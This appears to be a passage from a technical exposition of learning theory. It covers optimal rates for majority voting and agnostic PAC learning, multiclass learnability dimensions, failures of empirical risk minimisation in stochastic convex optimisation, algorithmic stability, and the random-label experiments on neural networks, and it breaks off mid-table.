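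For the vote of three, Aden-Ali and colleagues proved the optimal rate only for the expected risk. Their high-probability bound had an extra factor of $\log\log(n/d)$, which they conjectured was an artefact of the proof. Training the voters on separate data matters because voters trained on overlapping data can share errors. Simon had earlier proposed training three voters on the first third, the first two thirds and the whole sample, and Aden-Ali and colleagues showed that the double-logarithmic factor is unavoidable for this scheme on some problems.

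Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the conjecture in June 2026. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the vote's risk is at most

$$10^7\,\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

No learner can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, so the theorem establishes how the risk scales. But the constant is enormous. For $d=10$ and 95% confidence, the bound is vacuous below 130 million examples. The classical bound for a single minimiser is lower until $n$ has nearly two million digits, so it gives the better guarantee for any data set that could exist.

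Voting can also increase expected risk, because each voter gets only a third of the data. For thresholds on a line with evenly spread inputs, a minimiser that puts the threshold at the lowest "yes" example has an expected risk of about $1/n$. A vote of three such rules uses the middle of their three thresholds, and its expected risk is about $2.5/n$.

### When the best model makes a few errors

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) restates the result that ERM's sample size in the agnostic case is optimal up to constants. That result compares learners on the hardest distributions, where even the best model errs often. If the best model's risk, $\tau$, is only 1%, the problem is nearly realisable, and ERM probably has the same weakness as in the realisable case.

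It does. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, keep $\tau$ in the formulas. Leaving out the confidence terms and a smaller term that falls roughly as $1/n$, ERM's excess risk is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,d\ln(1/\tau)}{n}},\qquad\text{while the lower limit for any learner is of order}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,d}{n}}.$$

They prove that on some classes every proper learner incurs the factor $\sqrt{\ln(1/\tau)}$, for values of $\tau$ from about $d\ln(n/d)/n$ up to a constant. Such a learner needs about $\ln(1/\tau)$ times as much data, again up to constants. This factor is 4.6 for $\tau=0.01$ and 9.2 for $\tau=0.0001$.

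The island example can also illustrate their proof. Every berry is safe, but each rule in the class must label exactly ten kinds poisonous, so every rule makes some errors. Ten kinds are slightly rarer than the rest, and the best rule mislabels those ten. Suppose that in 200,000 tests an ordinary kind comes up 100 times on average and a rarer one 90 times. ERM labels the ten kinds with the lowest counts poisonous. By chance, about ten of the 1,990 ordinary kinds come up 75 times or fewer, while on average fewer than one of the rarer kinds does. ERM therefore mislabels mostly ordinary kinds, and its excess risk is about 0.0005 when $\tau$ is 0.0045. The logarithm appears because the lowest counts among many kinds lie further below the average than the lowest counts among few, and there are about $1/\tau$ kinds for each one that a rule must mislabel.

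Hanneke and colleagues also built an improper learner that avoids the extra factor unless $\tau$ is very small. It looks for two nearly optimal models that often disagree. Exactly one of them is wrong at each disagreement. These mistakes account for part of the models' total error, so both have an error rate below $\tau$ on the inputs where they agree. The learner repeats the search on those inputs. If it finds no such pair, all nearly optimal models make almost the same predictions, and comparing them takes less data. The final classifier uses one minimiser for inputs on which some pair disagreed and another for the rest.

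*An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, August 2026) closed the remaining gap with a different learner that is optimal at every value of $\tau$, up to a constant of $7\times10^8$.

### Learning curves for a fixed distribution

All these bounds fix the sample size first and then look for the worst distribution, so the hard case can change as $n$ grows. Someone who collects more data usually faces one distribution throughout. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, worked out how fast the expected excess risk then falls for the worst minimiser, when the constants may depend on the distribution. They compare their agnostic results with their earlier ones for the realisable case:

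| Class | Example | Agnostic | Realisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | The eleven papaya thresholds | $e^{-n}$ | $e^{-n}$ |
| Infinite, finite VC dimension | Thresholds on the whole numbers | faster than $n^{-1/2}$ | $1/n$ |
| Infinite, finite VC dimension | "Yes" to a single whole number | faster than $n^{-1/2}$ | $\log(n)/n$ |
| Infinite VC dimension | All polynomial classifiers | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

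The exponential rate comes from the gap in risk between the best model and the second-best model. In the papaya example, the risk of threshold 6 is 0.06 below that of its neighbours. ERM can return a neighbour only if it does at least as well as threshold 6 on the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most $e^{-0.0018n}$ for each neighbour. This bound is weak with 1,000 papayas, but with 10,000, the probability that ERM returns a different threshold is at most about 3 in 100 million. The uniform-convergence bound on excess risk for the same class and sample size is still 0.035, because it must also hold for distributions in which the gap is tiny.

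An infinite class may contain models whose risks are arbitrarily close to that of the best model, leaving no gap between it and the rest. If the class has finite VC dimension, the excess risk still falls faster than $n^{-1/2}$ on every distribution, but no single faster rate holds for all distributions. This is compatible with the worst-case rate of $n^{-1/2}$ because the proof of that rate uses a different distribution for each $n$, with competing models whose risks differ by about $1/\sqrt n$.

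If a class has infinite VC dimension, then for any rate, however slow, there is a distribution on which some minimiser's excess risk falls more slowly, or may not fall at all, as with the lookup table. In the realisable case, the logarithm also remains in the rate for some classes even when the distribution is fixed, as the third row of the table shows.

### A problem that one tie-breaking rule solves and another does not

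In the realisable case with two labels, a bad minimiser needs more data than a good one by at most a logarithmic factor. Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2014) found in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* that with many labels the gap can be unbounded.

Their example works like a town that may have a secret society. The inputs are the townspeople. The label of a member is the society's complete membership list, and the label of everyone else is a blank, written $*$. For each possible society $A$ the class contains one model:

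$$f_A(x)=\begin{cases}A & \text{if } x\in A,\\ * & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The town may be infinite, in which case $A$ is either finite or includes all but finitely many people.

One tie-breaking rule returns $f_\emptyset$, the classifier for a town with no society, unless the sample contains a member. A member's label reveals all of $A$, so the rule then returns $f_A$, which makes no errors. Since $f_\emptyset$ errs exactly on the members, the rule's risk exceeds $\varepsilon$ only if members have a total probability above $\varepsilon$ and none of them is in the sample. This happens with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$, so 300 examples give a risk of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the town.

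The other rule also fits the sample perfectly. When it has met only blanks, it concludes that everyone it has not met belongs to the society. Suppose there is no society, a million people are equally likely to turn up, and the sample has 10,000 examples. The rule is then wrong about at least 99% of the town. In an infinite town, one can always spread the probability over far more people than the sample contains, so no sample size is enough for every distribution, and the rule does not learn the class in Valiant's sense. (If the distribution stays fixed and the data keep growing, the rule does improve in the end, because the people it has not met become improbable.)

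The class is still learnable, even though uniform convergence fails here as well. It fails because, for every sample of blanks, the class contains a model with zero training loss and a risk close to 1.

This difference between the rules cannot arise with only two labels. If we replace every membership list with a plain "yes", the bad rule does as badly as before, and the good rule loses its advantage because one member's label no longer reveals the other members. The class now contains every finite set of people, so in an infinite town its VC dimension is infinite and no learner succeeds.

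Daniely and colleagues make this precise with two measures that Natarajan introduced in 1989. The graph dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs with a reference labelling such that, for every subset, some model agrees with the reference on that subset and differs from it on every other input in the set. It determines how much data the worst minimiser needs, up to a logarithm in $1/\varepsilon$. The Natarajan dimension has a stricter condition, which requires two labellings that differ on every input in the set and a class that contains every mixture of the two. It gives a lower limit on the data that any learner needs. When there are only two labels, a model that differs from the reference must give the other label, so both dimensions equal the VC dimension, and the worst minimiser cannot need much more data than the best learner. In the secret-society class, the Natarajan dimension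 is 1 and the graph dimension is the number of people in the town.

A finite number of labels $k$ limits how much more data some minimisers need than others, because the graph dimension is at most $4.67\log_2 k$ times the Natarajan dimension. For 1,000 labels, this bound is a factor of about 47.

### Which multiclass problems are learnable

The good rule returns only $f_\emptyset$ or the true $f_A$, whereas the bad one might return any model in the class. Daniely and colleagues propose the principle that a good minimiser should break ties so that, for each possible truth, it has few candidates to return. They prove, for example, that a minimiser that predicts only labels seen in the sample needs an amount of data governed by the Natarajan dimension. They conjectured that every class has some minimiser that needs only this much data.

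In *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (2022), Brukhim and colleagues disproved the conjecture by showing that a finite Natarajan dimension does not guarantee learnability. *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* (2023) recounts that their counterexample has a Natarajan dimension of 1 and that no learner of any kind succeeds on it.

A multiclass problem is learnable if and only if its DS dimension is finite. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz introduced this measure in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014). It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a finite collection of labellings where, for any labelling and any input, another labelling in the collection differs only on that input. A learner that knows the labels of all but one input therefore still cannot deduce the last label. With two labels, such a collection must contain every possible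 labelling, so the DS dimension is again the VC dimension.

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026) shows that $9.64\,(d_{DS}+\log(2/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples are enough in the realisable case, which is optimal up to the constant. The learner takes a majority vote among predictors that are not empirical risk minimisers. Each predictor lists the labellings that the class allows on the training inputs and the new input together. If the training labels leave several possible labels for the new input, a rule fixed in advance picks one. The rule is designed so that it does not decide against any one labelling too often. Binary classification is a special case, so a learner other than ERM achieves a bound with a small constant there too.

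In the agnostic case both dimensions matter. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds, and with Pabbaraju's result the sufficient sample size becomes, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{d_{DS}}{\varepsilon}+\frac{d_N+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $d_N$ is the Natarajan dimension. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) explains the two terms through the steps of its own argument. The learner first has to get the correct label onto a list of candidates, at a cost that depends on the DS dimension, and then has to choose from the list, at a cost that depends on the Natarajan dimension. For an excess risk of 0.01, one more unit of Natarajan dimension costs about a hundred times as many examples as one more unit of DS dimension.

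## Convex problems where every minimiser overfits

In the secret-society problem, ERM failed under one tie-breaking rule and succeeded under another. On some problems no tie-breaking rule can help, because the training loss has a single minimiser and it overfits, although other methods learn the same problem from the same data. The known examples come from stochastic convex optimisation, which looks easy because every local minimum of the training loss is also a global one.

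### The setting

A model is a vector $w$ of $d$ weights with length at most 1, so the class is the unit ball in $d$ dimensions. (From here on, $d$ is the number of weights, not the VC dimension.) Each example $z$ defines a loss $\ell(w,z)$ that is convex and Lipschitz in $w$. Convex means that the loss of a weighted average of two models is at most the same weighted average of their losses. Lipschitz here means that moving the weights by a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $r$.

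Linear regression with the absolute loss fits this definition if the inputs have length at most 1. Every minimiser does well for linear predictors, because their Rademacher complexity falls as $1/\sqrt n$ in any number of dimensions. Minimisers can overfit when the loss depends on the weights in a more complicated way. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that uniform convergence then takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples in the worst case, and that some minimisers need at least about $d/\varepsilon+1/\varepsilon^2$. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that about $d/\varepsilon+1/\varepsilon^2$ examples are also enough for every minimiser. One pass of stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example once, needs only about $1/\varepsilon^2$. The table leaves out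 constants and logarithms.

| Goal | Examples needed | With a million weights and $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | 10 billion |
| Excess risk of at most $\varepsilon$ for every minimiser | $d/\varepsilon+1/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 million |
| Excess risk of at most $\varepsilon$ for one pass of stochastic gradient descent | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 10,000 |

With $n$ samples, the worst minimiser has excess risk of order $d/n+1/\sqrt n$, while one pass of stochastic gradient descent has excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$. The ratio between the two can be arbitrarily large, whereas in binary classification no learner beats ERM by more than a logarithmic factor.

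The saving in the second row comes from convexity. Suppose that $w^*$, the model with the lowest population risk, lies inside the ball. Subtracting from each example's loss the tangent to that loss at $w^*$ leaves a remainder that is never negative and whose expected value is the excess risk. Because the remainders are never negative, the chance that a model with an excess risk of $2\varepsilon$ has a sample average remainder below $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially in $\varepsilon n$, not $\varepsilon^2n$. Carmon and colleagues compare this to coins. It takes about $1/\varepsilon$ tosses to tell a coin with a probability of heads of $\varepsilon$ from one with $2\varepsilon$, but about $1/\varepsilon^2$ to tell $1/2-\varepsilon$ from $1/2+\varepsilon$. A grid that covers the ball has roughly $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ models, and the union bound over them gives the term $d/\varepsilon$. The tangents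 account for the term $1/\varepsilon^2$.

### Why one pass works in any dimension

The rate for stochastic gradient descent goes back to Nemirovski and Yudin in 1983, and the proof is short. The optimiser starts at the origin. At step $t$ it computes the gradient $g_t$ of the loss on example $z_t$ and moves the weights by $-\eta g_t$. If they leave the ball, it moves them back to the nearest point in it, which cannot take them further from $w^*$. Since $g_t$ has length at most 1,

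$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2\le\|w_t-w^*\|^2-2\eta\,\langle g_t,\,w_t-w^*\rangle+\eta^2.$$

Adding this up over $n$ steps shows that the average of $\langle g_t,w_t-w^*\rangle$ is at most $1/(2\eta n)+\eta/2$. By convexity, each of these products is at least $\ell(w_t,z_t)-\ell(w^*,z_t)$. The optimiser computes $w_t$ before it uses $z_t$, so $z_t$ is a fresh test example for $w_t$, and the expected value of this difference is the expected excess risk of $w_t$. With $\eta=1/\sqrt n$, the average of the $w_t$ has an expected excess risk of at most $1/\sqrt n$. This bound is 0.01 for 10,000 examples and does not depend on the number of weights.

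The proof does not use the final model's training loss, which can be high. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) shows that this can happen when the number of weights is roughly proportional to $n$. On some such problems, the method's final model has nearly optimal population risk, but its training loss exceeds the minimum by a constant, so it does worse on the examples it trained on than on new ones.

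### From some bad minimisers to only bad ones

The first construction is from *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* by Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010). The learner looks for the centre of a cloud of points but sees only some coordinates of each point. The loss is the distance from $w$ to the point, measured over the visible coordinates. In the bad case, every point lies at the origin, and each coordinate of each point is visible independently with probability 1/2. The origin is then the best model, with a risk of 0. But if there are more than $2^n$ coordinates, then with probability above 0.63 at least one of them is hidden in all $n$ examples. The model with a weight of 1 on that coordinate and 0 on the others has a training loss of 0 but a population risk of 1/2, because a new example reveals the coordinate half the time.

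The origin also has zero training loss here, so a sensible tie-breaking rule would still solve the problem. To rule this out, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add the small term

$$0.01\sum_i 2^{-i}(w_i-1)^2,$$

which pulls every weight slightly towards 1. On a hidden coordinate, nothing in the training loss opposes this pull. The minimiser is now unique and lies on the surface of the ball, where every model has a risk of at least 1/2, while the origin has a risk of at most 0.01.

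This example needs over a million weights for 20 training examples and over $10^{30}$ for 100. It also doesn't show that approximate minimisers overfit. The pull halves from each coordinate to the next, and the first hidden coordinate is usually far down the list, so the training loss at the origin is typically only very slightly above the minimum. An optimiser that stopped just short of the minimum could still return a good model.

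Feldman removed the first weakness but brought back the ties. In $d$ dimensions one can choose at least $2^{d/6}$ directions such that any two are at least 60 degrees apart. Each example is a random set $V$ of these directions, which contains each direction with probability 1/2, and the loss is

$$\ell(w,V)=\max\Big\{\tfrac12,\ \max_{v\in V}\langle v,w\rangle\Big\}.$$

At the origin the loss is always 1/2, the lowest possible value. A model that equals one of the directions has a loss of 1 if $V$ contains that direction and 1/2 if not, so its population risk is 3/4. The probability that none of the $n$ examples contains a given direction is $2^{-n}$. If $n\le d/6$, there are at least $2^n$ directions, and the probability that at least one of them appears in no example is above 0.63. Any such direction is a minimiser with an excess risk of 1/4. For 100 examples, 600 weights are now enough.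 Feldman also showed that bad minimisers remain when the losses are smooth (their gradients change gradually) and when the learner adds a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values.

The origin is still a minimiser in Feldman's problem, and he left open whether a problem can have a single, bad minimiser when the number of dimensions is linear in the sample size. Adding random linear terms to the losses does not produce such a problem, because their average would have to favour the bad direction, which depends on the sample. Averages of linear functions converge uniformly, so the noise cannot align with whichever direction the sample misses.

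Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, answered the question in February 2026. In their problem each example is one of $2n$ equally likely items, so a sample of $n$ examples leaves out at least half of the items. The model has $6n$ weights in two groups. One group, the message, has a weight for each item. The other, the code, has $4n$ weights. The loss combines four parts:

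- A linear term in the message has its lowest training average when the weights are negative for items in the sample and positive for the rest. The best message is therefore a record of the sample.
- A link term is the maximum of many linear functions, one for each pattern of signs that the message could have. With the best message, the maximum is at the pattern that matches the sample, and the loss falls as the code weights move towards a direction assigned to that pattern.
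- A version of Feldman's loss adds a cost to that direction on every item with a positive sign, and no cost on the others.
- Small quadratic terms make the minimiser unique.

The positive signs belong to the items missing from the sample. The minimiser's code weights therefore point in a direction that adds no loss on the training examples but adds some on at least half of new ones. Every part of the loss is convex, including the link term, which is a maximum of linear functions.

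With probability at least 1/2, every model whose training loss is within about $n^{-3/2}$ of the lowest has an excess risk above a positive constant. With 10,000 examples, $n^{-3/2}$ is $10^{-6}$. The result extends to approximate minimisers because the quadratic terms make the training loss rise by at least $\lambda r^2/2$ at a distance $r$ from the minimiser, with $\lambda$ of order $n^{-3/2}$. A model whose training loss is within a small multiple of $\lambda$ of the lowest is therefore close to the minimiser and has nearly the same risk.

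The constant in the proof is below 0.00005. The $1/\sqrt n$ guarantee for stochastic gradient descent falls below this constant only with more than 400 million examples, so the theorem describes how risk scales, not how large it is on ordinary data sets.

A more important limit is that the theorem shows only that such problems exist, and typical convex problems may not be like them. The link term serves only to turn a record of the sample into a bad model, by comparing $2^{2n}$ sign patterns. Burla and Livni acknowledge this limit, but they chose the worst case because some methods succeed on every convex problem, which raises the question of whether the minimisers of convex problems share a property that explains this success. Their example rules this out, because these methods succeed even where every minimiser fails. It does not refute the claim that typical solutions of neural networks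 generalise, because a network's loss is not convex in its weights.

### Stability

The methods that succeed on every convex problem need a guarantee that does not depend on uniform convergence, and stability can provide one. A learning algorithm $A$ is $\beta$-stable if replacing one training example changes the learned model's loss on any example by at most $\beta$. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) gives a short proof that the expected generalisation gap of such an algorithm is at most $\beta$.

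Let $S$ be the sample, let $z_i'$ be a fresh example, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the sample with $z_i'$ in place of $z_i$. Consider two losses on the fresh example:

$$\ell\big(A(S^{(i)}),z_i'\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\ell\big(A(S),z_i'\big).$$

The model on the left has trained on $z_i'$, so the left side is an expected training loss. The model on the right has not, so the right side is the expected population risk. The two models come from samples that differ in one example, so their losses differ by at most $\beta$. Averaging over $i$ completes the proof.

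This argument depends only on the models the algorithm returns, not on what else the class contains. A lookup table is unstable because replacing one stored example can change its loss on that example from 0 to 1, so $\beta=1$ and the bound is vacuous.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that stability is also necessary in a certain sense. For any learning problem with a bounded loss, if some algorithm succeeds on all distributions, then some stable algorithm does too, and its training loss approaches the lowest possible value as the sample grows. Their theorem uses a weaker, averaged form of stability.

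### Adding a penalty

One can make ERM stable by adding a penalty on large weights. Instead of the training loss alone, the learner minimises

$$L_S(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

Let $w_S$ be the minimiser of this sum, let $w_{S'}$ be the minimiser after one example changes, and let $r$ be the distance between them. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards, so on the original sample $w_{S'}$ scores at least $\lambda r^2/2$ worse than $w_S$. But $w_{S'}$ is the best model on a sample that differs in only one example, and that example has weight $1/n$. This limits the difference in score to $2r/n$. Together,

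$$\frac{\lambda}{2}r^2\le\frac{2r}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\le\frac{4}{\lambda n}.$$

Since the loss is Lipschitz, no loss changes by more than $4/(\lambda n)$, and penalised ERM is stable to that degree.

A stronger penalty makes the algorithm more stable but moves it further from the models that fit the data best. The best model $w^*$ has length at most 1, so its penalty is at most $\lambda/2$. The expected excess risk is therefore at most

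$$\frac{\lambda}{2}+\frac{4}{\lambda n}.$$

With 10,000 examples, the trade-off looks like this:

| $\lambda$ | Cost of the penalty | Cost of instability | Bound on excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0008 | 0.25 |

The two terms in the bound are equal at $\lambda=\sqrt{8/n}$, where the bound is about $2.8/\sqrt n$. This matches the rate of stochastic gradient descent up to a constant, again in any dimension. A much weaker penalty can fail. Burla and Livni show that for $\lambda$ between $n^{-3/2}$ and $n^{-1/2}$, an objective with curvature $\lambda$ can have a minimiser whose excess risk is of order $1/(\lambda n^{3/2})$, which is constant when $\lambda=n^{-3/2}$.

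The penalised minimiser also approximately minimises the plain training loss, coming within $\lambda/2$ of the minimum. So every convex problem has good models whose training loss is within about $n^{-1/2}$ of the minimum, but on some problems all models within about $n^{-3/2}$ are bad. Nobody knows yet whether all approximate minimisers can be bad at a tolerance between these two.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the penalty does not succeed here by keeping the learner within a smaller class, which is how textbooks often explain such penalties. Suppose that, in the problem with hidden coordinates, the learner instead minimised the plain training loss over weights of length at most $r$. If all points lie at the origin, $r$ must shrink to 0 as the sample grows. If they all lie at distance 1, $r$ must approach 1. Since the learner has no advance information about which case holds, no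 limit fixed in advance works for both, but a single choice of $\lambda$ does.

Uniform convergence still fails after adding the penalty. A model with a weight of 1 on a hidden coordinate still has a generalisation gap of 1/2, since the penalty adds the same amount to its training loss and population risk. ERM on the penalised loss nevertheless succeeds. This is compatible with Vapnik's key theorem because the theorem uses a strict form of consistency. After discarding all models with a risk below any given threshold, the lowest training loss among the rest must still converge to the lowest risk among them. Vapnik added this condition to exclude trivial classes, but it also excludes these nontrivial penalised problems.

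### Stopping gradient descent early

An optimiser can also be stable without a penalty if it stops early enough. Hardt and colleagues proved this for stochastic gradient descent on smooth convex losses by comparing two copies trained on samples that differ in one example. Because the loss is smooth and convex, a step on the same example does not move the copies further apart if the step size $\eta$ is small enough. They move apart only on the example that differs, which comes up about once every $n$ steps, and then by at most $2\eta$. After $T$ steps the algorithm is therefore $2\eta T/n$-stable. If training stops when $\eta T=\sqrt n$, the expected generalisation gap is at most $2/\sqrt n$, even after several passes through the data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the approach extends to non-convex losses, but with a much weaker bound.

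The losses in the constructions by Feldman and by Burla and Livni have kinks, where the gradient jumps. Two copies on opposite sides of a kink can move apart even when they train on the same example. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, showed that convexity still limits the damage. Leaving aside the example that differs, each step adds at most $4\eta^2$ to the squared distance between the copies, so after $T$ steps they are at most $2\eta\sqrt T$ apart. For gradient descent on the full training set, the complete stability bound is

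$$4\Big(\eta\sqrt T+\frac{\eta T}{n}\Big),$$

and no better bound holds in general, apart from the constant. To bound the excess risk, one adds the optimisation error, which is at most $1/(2\eta T)+\eta/2$.

The usual settings, $T=n$ and $\eta=1/\sqrt n$, give $\eta\sqrt T=1$, which makes the bound vacuous. This is not just a weakness of the proof, because Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, built problems on which gradient descent with these settings has excess risk of order $d/n+1/\sqrt n$, as bad as the worst minimiser.

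Smaller steps and a longer run solve the problem. With $T=n^2$ and $\eta=n^{-3/2}$,

$$\eta\sqrt T=\frac{1}{\sqrt n},\qquad\frac{\eta T}{n}=\frac{1}{\sqrt n},\qquad\frac{1}{\eta T}=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

The excess risk is then at most about $8.5/\sqrt n$. For 10,000 examples the bound is 0.085, but the run takes 100 million steps, each of which uses all 10,000 examples. One pass of stochastic gradient descent guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.01 after computing 10,000 gradients.

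Training for longer lowers the training loss further but can raise the population risk. The upper bound suggests this, since $\eta T/n$ keeps growing, but for years the known lower bounds left open whether it really happens within a realistic number of dimensions and steps. Burla and Livni proved that it does. If $\eta T$ exceeds $\sqrt n$, there is a problem with $6n$ weights on which the excess risk of gradient descent is at least of order

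$$\min\Big\{\sqrt{\frac{\eta T}{n^{3/2}}},\,1\Big\}.$$

We can isolate the effect of this term by using 10,000 examples and shrinking the step size as $T$ grows, so that $\eta\sqrt T$ stays at 0.01. All loss and risk figures in the table omit constants.

| Steps | Step size | Training loss above its minimum, at most | Excess risk on the worst problem, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n^2=10^8$ | $10^{-6}$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
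| $n^3=10^{12}$ | $10^{-8}$ | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| $n^4=10^{16}$ | $10^{-10}$ | 0.000001 | 1 |

In the last row, gradient descent is close enough to the minimum for the theorem about approximate minimisers to apply. The middle row shows that the risk can rise well before that point. The upper bound in that row is already vacuous, so the exact rate is unknown. These lower bounds do not cover smooth losses.

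Stochastic gradient descent can overfit much sooner if it reuses its examples. Its guarantee for the first pass relies on each example being new. Stability can't provide that guarantee, because the stability term $\eta\sqrt T$ equals 1 at the usual step size. By the end of the first pass, the weights can contain a record of the whole training set, which can direct later steps towards a bad model. Vansover-Hager and colleagues proved that on some non-smooth problems, a second pass at the same step size raises the excess risk from order $1/\sqrt n$ to a constant. From the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess risk is of order $1/(\eta T)+\eta\sqrt T$. Even with the best fixed step size for two passes, this is about $n^{-1/4}$, or 0.1 for 10,000 examples, compared with 0.01 after one pass. Bringing the guarantee back to $1/\sqrt n$ takes about $n$ passes with much smaller steps.

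## Networks large enough to fit random labels

A neural network often has more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit every example. Some of these minimisers are as useless on new data as the lookup table, but those that training finds usually do well. Uniform convergence over the whole class cannot explain this.

### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained the same image classifiers on true labels and on random ones. Their main data set, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. For the second run they replaced every training label with one drawn at random. These labels were unrelated to the images, so no model trained on them could be expected to exceed about 10% accuracy on test images. Both runs used the same optimiser (stochastic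 gradient descent) with the same settings. The runs in the table used no explicit regularisation, meaning no penalty on large weights or other measures added to prevent overfitting.

| Network | Weights (millions) | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
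| Small AlexNet | 1.39 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted images whose pixels were pure noise. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy on random labels. With true labels, it reached 99.53% training accuracy and 59.80% test accuracy.

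When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, training error stayed at zero and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks still learned the pattern that remained in the data while memorising the random labels.

Two explicit regularisers, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy modestly, from 85.75% to 89.05%. With the penalty alone, the network could still fit random labels perfectly.

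Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line and gives each one its own hidden unit, which is zero up to a point just before that input and rises after it. Setting the units' output weights in order from left to right fits each label without changing the network's output on earlier inputs. For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, about 102,000 weights are enough, far fewer than in any network in the table.

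### What the experiment rules out

A simple count already suggests trouble. A network with one million 32-bit weights has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the finite-class bound on the generalisation gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{32{,}000{,}000\,\ln 2+\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 50{,}000}}\approx 15,$$

although an error rate cannot exceed 1. It would take about 11 million examples to bring the bound down to 1, and about 1.1 billion to bring it to 0.1.

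The VC dimension of a class does not depend on the labels in the data, and neither does the Rademacher complexity of its predictions, so a bound built from either has the same value for true and random labels. On random labels, the small Inception network's gap between training and test error was 0.90, so a valid bound has to be about that large. The bound is then just as large for the true labels, where the gap was only 0.14. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about $\beta$-stability, which has to hold on every possible sample, whatever its labels.

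In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that the experiment also counts against the objection that the optimiser reaches only a small part of the class, one simple enough for the classical theory. The same optimiser reached the models that fit random labels.

These results are consistent with the equivalence theorem for yes-or-no classifiers, which concerns success on every distribution. A network that succeeds on photographs with true labels does not succeed on every distribution. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) makes the same distinction, noting that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability and still fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

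### Only the models that training returns

After 2016, many researchers tried to rescue uniform convergence by applying it only to the models that training returns on real data. They usually measured the size of the trained weights and bounded the generalisation gap for all networks with weights of that size. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that even this approach can fail.

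They first trained a five-layer network on different amounts of MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. Test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, but two prominent bounds of this kind grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, because the weights moved further from their starting values when there were more examples to fit. With ten times the data, the error shrank by a factor of about 2.7, while the bounds grew by a factor of almost 5 or more. These runs updated the weights after every example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

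Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem covers every choice of a smaller class. They exclude any collection of training sets with total probability at most $\delta$ and keep only the models that training returns on the rest. No class that contains the returned model with probability $1-\delta$ could be smaller. They describe a problem on which all these models have a population risk near 0, yet the uniform bound on the gaps between their population and empirical risks is near 1.

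In that problem, each input has two parts. The first is a signal that points one way for label $+1$ and the opposite way for label $-1$. The second is random noise, unrelated to the label, spread over a huge number of coordinates. The learner takes one gradient step from zero, which amounts to adding up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The result is a linear classifier whose score is positive for one label and negative for the other. Multiply each score by the correct label, so that a positive number means a correct prediction. With 10,000 examples and 10 million noise coordinates, the scores are roughly as follows:

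| Input | Contribution of the signal | Contribution of the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | 4 |
| A training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| A training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

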